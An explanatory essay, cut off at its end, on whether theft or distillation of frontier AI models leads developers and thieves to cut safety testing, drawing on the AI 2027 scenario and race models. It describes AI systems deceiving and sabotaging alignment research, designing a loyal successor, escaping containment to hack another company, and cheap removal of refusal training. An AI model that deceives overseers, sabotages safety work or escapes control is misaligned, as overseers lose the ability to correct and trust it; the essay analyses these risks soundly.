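# How the theft of an AI model could push both the victim and the thief to cut safety

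## What a model theft takes from the victim and gives to the thief

In AI governance, model theft means copying a trained AI model without its developer's permission. Most of the concern is about misuse, since a thief could use a powerful model for hacking or weapons work. Another concern is that the developer may shorten its safety testing to regain its head start, and the thief may use the model before testing it properly because newer models will soon overtake it. Two open questions are whether a theft really leads both sides to test less and whether a promise could prevent this. Most writing on the subject is about a hypothetical Chinese theft from an American laboratory, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. The thief could also be a company or a criminal group, which would change some of the arguments.

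The thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Anyone with the weight files and suitable hardware can run the model. Training a leading model takes huge computing facilities, specialist staff and billions of dollars, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of reporting by the Financial Times. A thief gets much of the result without paying for the training.

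A developer's lead over a rival is how many months earlier it reaches a given level of capability. Its safety margin is the time, staff and computing power it gives to testing and safeguards beyond what it needs to make the model work. A developer with a long lead can keep a wide safety margin and stay ahead. If testing causes a two-month delay while the rival keeps up its pace, a developer that started six months ahead would still be four months ahead, but one that started one month ahead would fall behind.

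Developers can deploy a model internally, for example to write code or do AI research, or externally, by offering it to outsiders. Internal use can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*. So a developer that tests carefully before external release but rushes its models into internal use has already reduced its safety margin, and outsiders may not notice.

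### Weights, answers and research secrets

If a developer is six months ahead of a rival and finishes a new model in January, the rival would normally have something as good in July. If the rival copies the weights the week the model is finished, it has the model running in February. The victim can still sell the model and use it for research. Unlike the theft of a physical weapon or machine, copying the weights shrinks the victim's lead without reducing its capability.

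The thief has a finished model but hasn't necessarily learned how to build the next one. The victim regains its lead when it completes a successor, unless the stolen model has sped up the thief's own research. How long the stolen model stays better than anything the thief could build itself therefore depends on how fast everyone else is progressing.

Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief the hardware to run it. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000, Transformer reported. Stolen weights would let a company with that shortage skip the training run it lacks the chips for. It would still need chips to run the model, and many more to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies for research. A criminal group with a few rented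 servers could use the same weights for a handful of hacking jobs and little else.

The thief gets only some of the victim's safeguards. A developer filters and monitors what customers do with its model, but a thief running its own copy escapes those restrictions. If the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, the stolen copy will refuse them too, but that training is cheap to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download) at a few thousand dollars of computing. The thief decides whether the stolen model gets new safeguards and whether anyone tests it again in its new setting.

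Distillation is a slower way to copy a model than stealing its weights. The copier sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model transfers abilities without access to the weights, but unlike a weight thief, the copier needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. The copier can also learn only from what the victim offers to outsiders, so a model used only internally is safe from distillation. Distillation can follow the victim's progress, whereas someone who stole weights has to break in again to get the next version. When Anthropic released a new model during one alleged campaign, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's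 *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

A thief can also take research secrets, such as training methods, data preparation methods and the design of a planned model. The thief must then spend months using its own chips to train a model before it benefits, so the victim's lead hardly shrinks at first. But a better method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, which makes the victim's lead harder to rebuild. After a theft of weights alone, the victim can hope to regain its old lead by finishing its next model. An intruder with enough access to copy the weights may well find the secrets too, and a victim that can't tell which were taken has to plan for the loss of both.

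### What a hurried developer could cut

Developers describe their testing in system cards, documents they publish with a new model. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to measure how much the model would help with, for instance, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Staff also run alignment tests, in which they look for deception, sabotage and attempts to escape oversight. Outsiders evaluate models too, which matters because a developer has an interest in passing its own tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

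The last part of the margin is staged release, in which a developer offers the model to a few trusted users and may widen access later. The best-known recent case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the House Homeland Security Committee describes as a model deemed too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026.

Some safety steps take more time than others. Staff can run many capability tests side by side, and can start on early versions while training continues. Outside evaluators usually need something close to the final model, so their weeks of work tend to delay the release. Staged release can delay the full income from a model by months. A developer in a hurry would save the most time by shortening the steps that involve outsiders, but the outsiders would notice. Probably nobody outside the company would know if it cut an internal alignment test from three weeks to one.

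### The public record up to December 2026

The large cases of copying made public in 2026 are accusations of distillation. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer its models commercially in China, and it says the three companies gained access through resellers who ran large networks of false accounts. It traced them through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, help from other companies that had seen the same actors. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China the same month that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers.

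In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Reuters saw the letter and reported on it in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), published in The Standard. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total exceeds that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

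The American government has made the same charge. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say it has become the core of these companies' development strategy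 and makes development significantly shorter and cheaper. They also say Z.AI was copying reasoning abilities from two recent American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek did the copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, but then the dates are wrong. The inconsistency doesn't refute the main accusation, which several American companies have made separately, but it is a reason to be careful with the particulars. Another reason is that Anthropic supplies much of the evidence and also campaigns for the chip export controls that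 the evidence is supposed to justify.

On 9 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry says that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington is defending a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures and, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private commercial interests. In Xinhua's report the ministry defends distillation in general but doesn't address the American complaint about fraudulent accounts, which that defence doesn't cover.

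Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper. Around 1 October, Ro Khanna, the Democratic representative for Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for a description of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft could instantly wipe out the American lead, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger everyone. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy had responded when Alper's story appeared (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, in French).

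The closest reported case to a weight theft that autumn was a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and investigators found that the intruders had in some cases reached "partially created" AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. A second breach followed on 24 October. Access to a model does not prove that anyone copied it, and a customer's unfinished model is far from a leading laboratory's best model.

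The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that leading developers are safe, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and a victim may not know. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. At that level a company can fend off ordinary attacks but is vulnerable to espionage by the most capable states. Anthropic acknowledged that it has to invest more against such states, while OpenAI pointed to its several layers of protection, according to Newsit. Tighter access controls and restrictions on research data can slow the development of new models, so a victim that adds them after a theft may lose some speed just when it wants to go faster.

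As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a rival running weights stolen from a leading laboratory, so nobody had observed how the victim and the thief behave after such a theft. The evidence on whether they would test less is indirect and comes from formal models, an experiment, and how developers have behaved when they lost ground in other ways.

### How much lead there is to lose

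Estimates of the American lead over Chinese developers in late 2026 run from about four to six and a half months, depending on the measure. They usually count the months between the first American and the first Chinese model to reach a chosen score on a benchmark, or on an index that combines several. The result also varies with the skill tested and the dates used. Counting from public releases misses models each side is already using internally, and understates the lead of a developer that holds its models back for testing.

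Washington worries most about cyber capability. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to remain safely six months behind in this area. Its example is a Zhipu model that came five months after Mythos Preview and, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks at about the same level. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The bigger change is that Zhipu published the weights, which gave anyone access to a capability that an American company had held back.

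Copying may already have narrowed the measured gap. If distillation contributes as much as the American agencies allege, Chinese developers would be further behind without it, and a theft of weights would take away what remains of the lead. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has narrowed the gap. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July, Transformer pointed out that it was unknown how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

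A lead in months is also weak evidence of who can build the next model faster. OpenAI planned to give its automated research assistant alone about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total, by Transformer's estimate, and Liang expected the chip shortage to last at least three years. A thief in DeepSeek's position could catch up temporarily by stealing a model and still have far fewer chips than the victim to train the next one.

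## The case that a theft makes both sides hurry

People who expect a theft to make both sides hurry argue that it shortens the victim's lead, and that a developer with a short lead can't stop for long without falling behind. Suppose its staff find signs that a new model is deceiving them, and they need three months to work out why. The model is equally dangerous whatever the lead, but after a theft, a three-month pause is much more likely to put the developer behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model of this trade-off between speed and safety.

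The victim's government may also push it to hurry. A company that loses its best model to a foreign state will probably tell its government, and officials are likely to take the theft as proof that the other country is racing. They may then press the developer to finish its next model quickly instead of asking for more tests. This argument applies only if the thief could plausibly build the next model first. If a criminal group stole the weights, officials would worry about hacking and weapons, but not about losing a race to the group.

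The thief knows that the victim will speed up and guard its next model better. The stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until the thief can build one as good itself. If the thief expects that to take eight months and careful testing takes three, testing uses up more than a third of that time. So the thief is tempted to use the model immediately, probably for its own AI research, where outsiders can't see how much testing it did. The victim's government assumes this is happening and expects the rival to speed up, which gives the victim another reason to shorten its own tests.

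Some American policy advice already treats copying as part of an escalating contest. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described methods he attributed to Chinese companies and state-backed operatives, giving distillation as his first example. He called these methods "inherently escalatory", argued that their extreme form would involve substantial support from China's national security services, and urged the American government to act pre-emptively. A theft of weights would take away more of the lead at once than distillation does, so it would probably produce stronger language.

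### One chance to steal

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues follow an imagined theft and its consequences month by month. They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and say much of it is guesswork. The leading American developer is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI.

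OpenBrain's model at that point, Agent-1, makes the company's algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) 50% faster. Chinese intelligence agencies believe they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 now could make China's research almost 50% faster. If they wait, they might get a much better model, but OpenBrain's defences might also become too strong.

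China waits for a stronger model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and China steals it in February. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails, partly because it has waited too long.

A thief that expects only one chance has a reason to wait for the most useful model it can still steal. Waiting makes the theft more damaging, because the victim loses much of its lead just as its models begin to speed up research. The thief also comes under more pressure, because it can't count on getting a replacement when the stolen model falls behind.

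### What happens after the theft

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and shows it to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but they come too late to prevent the theft. OpenBrain detects the theft as it happens and tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race".

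The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they achieve little because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Some strategists hope that the threat of such sabotage would deter a rival from racing ahead, but in the scenario the sabotage comes after the theft. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

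DeepCent scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently to speed up its own research. Its chips are worse than OpenBrain's and come in several kinds, which makes them hard to use together. Agent-2 is good at fixing such problems, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

OpenBrain doesn't cut its testing right after the theft. It builds Agent-3 in March, its safety team starts trying to align the model in April, and months of testing follow. The company generally expects anyone who doubts its safety methods to prove them wrong, but AI 2027 doesn't say that the theft caused this attitude. The clearest case of hurried testing before October comes in July, when outside evaluators get a smaller version of Agent-3 one week before its public release. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous, but OpenBrain releases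 it anyway. AI 2027 describes that release as a response to American competitors, whose models are approaching what OpenBrain had in January.

Tighter security also does some harm to safety work. OpenBrain's defence contract requires everyone who works on its models to have a security clearance, and in May the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. It therefore loses people who might have argued for caution. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* claims that, at real companies, security strong enough to stop a state would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research. A victim could therefore do less safety work after a theft even if nobody decided to cut it.

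By August, DeepCent has tested and deployed the stolen model and trained it further. AI 2027 doesn't say how thorough the testing was. DeepCent is now two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but the theft is only part of the reason, since China has also pooled its companies' computing power and kept stealing research secrets. DeepCent still works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips.

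In June OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every month, and by August it is going more than twice as fast. Its two-month lead is therefore worth at least two years of progress at the old pace, and a month spent on testing sets it back as much as a year would have before. If AI research speeds up like this, developers will be under growing pressure to skip tests whether or not anyone steals a model. A theft adds to that pressure by bringing the rival closer.

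### The decision in October

In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's staff soon find signs that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those they tried to give it. It seems to be quietly sabotaging their alignment research. The safety team wants to shut it off and go back to Agent-3 until they understand the problem. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

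A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the American lead, unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

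AI 2027 has two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in each. In the first, it votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone.

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that staff can read, but it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December, the slowdown has used up OpenBrain's lead and DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain pulls ahead again because the President has used emergency powers to shut down the five largest trailing American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, raising its share of the world total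 from 20% to 50%.

The theft eight months earlier matters to this decision because it helped bring DeepCent so close. The AI 2027 website says the theft "worsens competitive pressures" by reducing the American lead. It also says that the people deciding whether to slow down stand to lose a lot of power if they do. Some of them might have voted to continue even without the theft.

Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and raised the arms race as an obstacle. Vance said he didn't know. According to the same response, readers broadly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China and miss its warning about unsafe AI.

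In the slowdown ending, DeepCent takes its own safety shortcut in January 2028. It has learned what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. But it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a quick alignment method that doesn't make the model much weaker. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. The Chinese leadership "succumbs to wishful thinking", and DeepCent picks a method that looks fine to everyone present. This is the scenario's best example of a trailing developer cutting safety work under pressure, but it comes almost a year after the theft, and DeepCent-1 isn't the model that DeepCent stole.

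### Whether a second theft would be worth it

Some readers wondered why China steals only Agent-2 when Agent-3 and Agent-4 would be worth more. One author later said the choice had been a toss-up. OpenBrain and the government could easily make another theft harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so another theft would have gained it too little to justify the extra effort.

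The scenario's numbers support this. After the theft, OpenBrain limits how fast data can leave its computing centres, so copying Agent-3 the same way would take more than three months. By then DeepCent, which is two months behind, should have a model about as good.

A commenter on the published scenario was less sure, and guessed that China would have stolen the results of OpenBrain's later training, and probably a full set of weights as well, because the trend was towards smaller models, which are easier to steal. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates security for research secrets separately from security for weights. In the story, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy.

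A thief that can also steal the victim's next model has less reason to rush the first one into use. The victim is worse off, because it can no longer count on regaining its lead by finishing a successor.

### Aschenbrenner's argument about the safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the argument more directly in 2024, in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*. The theft he fears most is of a model that can do AI research by itself, taken just before such models start to improve AI very quickly. China could use it to automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He expects China might then skip every safety precaution, because being even a few months ahead could bring a decisive military advantage. The United States would have to race as well, and "any margin for ensuring superintelligence is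 safe would disappear". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.)

He doesn't think a slight lead would be enough for the United States. He argues that a developer with a lead of one to two years has a reasonable margin to get safety right. It could, for example, spend an extra six months on alignment research at the most dangerous stage, or give leaders time to think before they decide. A lead of one to two months is too short for either.

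Weak security can use up the margin even without a theft. Aschenbrenner thinks protecting weights against a state takes years of preparation. A company that reaches the dangerous stage unprepared must then either continue, which in his view hands its models to China, or stop until its security is good enough and risk losing its lead. Either way, it has less time for safety. He accepts that security measures slow research, but argues that the United States is better off working at 90% of full speed and keeping its advantage than working at full speed and losing all of it.

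His argument applies to only some thefts. In 2024 he wrote that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, without the methods behind it wouldn't help China much. He worried more about the methods, which he thought could help China as much as having at least ten times the computing power. He also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, but it's unclear from the public record whether he was right, since the large accusations made that year were about distillation.

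### What the argument depends on

A theft can reduce safety work only if developers would otherwise have used their lead for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves describe a developer that is unwilling to do this. In the race ending, DeepCent falls three months behind, and a frightened Chinese leadership offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Their lead has grown by a month, but they are no more cautious than before. If real developers behave like this, a theft takes away time that they would never have used for testing.

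The thief has to expect the stolen model to lose its value quickly, or it would have time to test the model first. How quickly that happens depends on the thief's own progress as well as the victim's. In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is still using and improving the stolen Agent-2 in August 2027, six months after the theft, although OpenBrain is already well past it. If a stolen model helps with research, the thief keeps the better methods it found even after the model is outdated. That gives the thief a reason to start early, but it also means that a few weeks of testing wouldn't waste the whole theft.

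Finally, each side has to react to what it thinks the other is doing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, objects that these reactions depend partly on how people describe the rivalry, and that talk of a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous race more likely. The group behind *AI 2027* doesn't conclude from its scenario that the United States should race. Axios reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

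The victim also has to know about the theft. OpenBrain discovers it the same morning, which lets the American government retaliate at once. If OpenBrain hadn't noticed, it would have kept to its old schedule, at least until DeepCent's progress made it suspicious. DeepCent could then have tested Agent-2 for longer without expecting OpenBrain to speed up in response.

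## The cases that a theft changes little, or leads to restraint

Some critics of this argument think developers would cut their tests about as much without a theft. Others think a theft could slow both sides down, because rivals with the same dangerous model have less to gain by rushing and fear the same disaster.

### Rivals at home

American developers already compete with one another. Khanna's letter went to five of them. If another American company is only a month behind the victim, the victim was already hurrying before the theft, and a thief that catches up adds little pressure. Even in AI 2027, OpenBrain makes its most hurried release in response to American competitors.

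In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) models a race among American developers with no foreign rival. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Faster research also raises the hazard, the chance per month of a disaster that ruins all the developers, given that it hasn't happened yet. Each developer gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger it adds, so it goes faster than the developers would if they chose together.

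In Gan's main case, each developer spends 11% of its computing power on capability research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan chose the inputs for illustration (the 75% comes from a worked example by the group behind AI 2027), so the direction of the change matters more than the figures.

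Gan doesn't model theft, but a thief that catches up with the victim is roughly one more competitor. In his model, adding a fifth developer to a race of four doesn't change their speed, because they are already at the limit, but adding a third to a race of two makes them much faster. So the view that a theft changes little is most plausible when the victim already has several close rivals at home. Gan also tries a version in which each new competitor adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Developers in that version may spend less on research as competitors join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

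A victim might not have used its lead for testing even without the theft, just as OpenBrain doesn't in the race ending. Gan's figures suggest why a company might think slowing down alone isn't worth it. When one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three would reduce it to 6%. But testing also protects a company from faults in its own model, whatever its rivals do. Laboratories also did pause some work in 2026.

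### What a thief can do with stolen weights

The thief may have less reason to hurry than the race argument assumes. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee goes through the possible motives and finds several weak. He spent only about an hour on the list, but it covers more motives than most writing on the subject.

Selling access to the stolen model probably wouldn't be profitable. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model was still unreleased, the victim could release its best model and undercut the thief. The thief could try to sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts that gap at about six months and says it has been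 stable for several years. By that estimate, stealing a model already on sale would put the thief about six months ahead of someone who downloads a free one.

The weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. According to Banerjee, they show the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and not much else. However, a model trained on the company's internal documents might reveal research secrets when the thief questions it. A reader objected that current models can't explain how their developers trained them, and that the files might show more about the architecture than Banerjee says. What the weights reveal matters less if the intruder also took research secrets, which Banerjee thinks likely.

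A thief that only wants the model for surveillance or weapons work doesn't become a new rival in the race. Banerjee's main exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his example, a model that makes research five times faster could let a lagging country overtake the leader. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 describe this kind of theft, so Banerjee disagrees with them mainly about how much other thefts matter.

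A thief might also skip testing even if it isn't in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that give leading companies a reason to deploy models safely. If a criminal group skips tests because it has no customers or regulators to satisfy, a promise by the victim not to speed up wouldn't change what the group does.

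### Whether an insecure lead is worth racing for

The threat of theft could also weaken the race before anyone steals anything. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking. People who want to race usually assume that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that domination may require a large lead, which is hard to keep because states can steal models from companies with today's security. The loser could catch up by theft if it was skilled enough to use and improve what it stole.

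In a simple game that illustrates the effect, two countries each decide whether to race. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Usual view: race | 4 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: race | 3 | 1 |

On the usual view, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because racing makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate. Theft is one of their reasons for lowering the payoff from racing alone.

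They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their table shows only that racing is no longer always better than holding back. The two are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races. In this table, a country that is unsure what its rival will do therefore loses nothing by racing. Their case depends more on the claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, which is what the victim's government may think it faces after a theft.

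Two short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum extend the point about theft. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less bad, so both sides have less reason to race. Better security would then give them more reason to race. Peter Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, makes the same argument but also gives evidence against it. If theft made AI development pointless, investors would stay away, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with security that a state could almost certainly defeat. Banerjee's point about prices may explain this. A company can earn a lot from its customers even if a foreign government also has the model, so investors don't need its weights to stay secret from everyone.

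Gan models the idea formally by assuming that every developer publishes its findings immediately, so they all work from the same point. Nobody can get ahead, and each developer's research adds to a danger that it shares in full. In his three-developer case, the average share of computing power used for research then falls from 50% to 0.06%, the same as under a rule that binds everyone. He warns that delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the result.

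A single theft does not remove the reason for racing, because it gives the thief only one model and the victim can still get ahead with the next. Leaks would have to continue, and flow both ways, to have that effect. The victim is more likely to tighten its security, as OpenBrain does, and if that works, its next lead will be worth more than the one it lost.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

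*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the most careful argument for restraint. It examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to, and its argument doesn't rely on leaks.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing how much capability the world can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold, but once the more capable firm is above it, there is a hazard of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard never falls as that firm gets further above the threshold, and usually rises. It continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the firm's capability.

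A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at rate α − β. Both discount future profit at a rate r, which must be larger than α − β because otherwise the value of racing without disaster would be infinite.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. They can pace, moving at speed g to stay level with safety. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) with no danger, and the discounted total is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race instead, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard, assumed to be a constant λ. The hazard reduces the expected value of future profits just as extra discounting would, so the total is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

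Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

The discount rate cancels, leaving λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

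With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, profits grow by 0.2 a year if the firms race and by 0.1 if they pace. The firms therefore prefer to pace if the effective hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. If safety moved faster, at g = 0.9, the firms would give up less by pacing, and a hazard of 0.02 a year would be enough to make them prefer it.

### When restraint can last

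Preferring that both pace isn't the same as being willing to pace when the rival might race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. They concentrate on strategies that depend only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold at that moment. The result has three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with the threshold can't keep pacing forever. Either would do better by racing, whatever the other did.
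- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. A leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

For example, if α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is still 0.5, the upper limit is 0.25. Both outcomes are then possible for effective hazards from 0.10 to 0.25 a year.

In most of that middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example (with other parameters) of a leader that slows down to stay safe while its rival keeps racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it's enough to make a selfish leader race.

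Industry leaders have described a similar problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper on a related model.

### A theft in the model

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss theft, so the following is inferred from their equations. A theft lets the thief catch up with the victim immediately. It doesn't change the best model in existence, so the distance above the safety threshold stays the same.

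Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to keep racing or wait for the other firm. Two tied firms race while they are below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are already above it, but not too far, they pause until safety catches up and then pace. If they are further above, they race, because a long pause would leave them exposed to the danger without any growth in profit.

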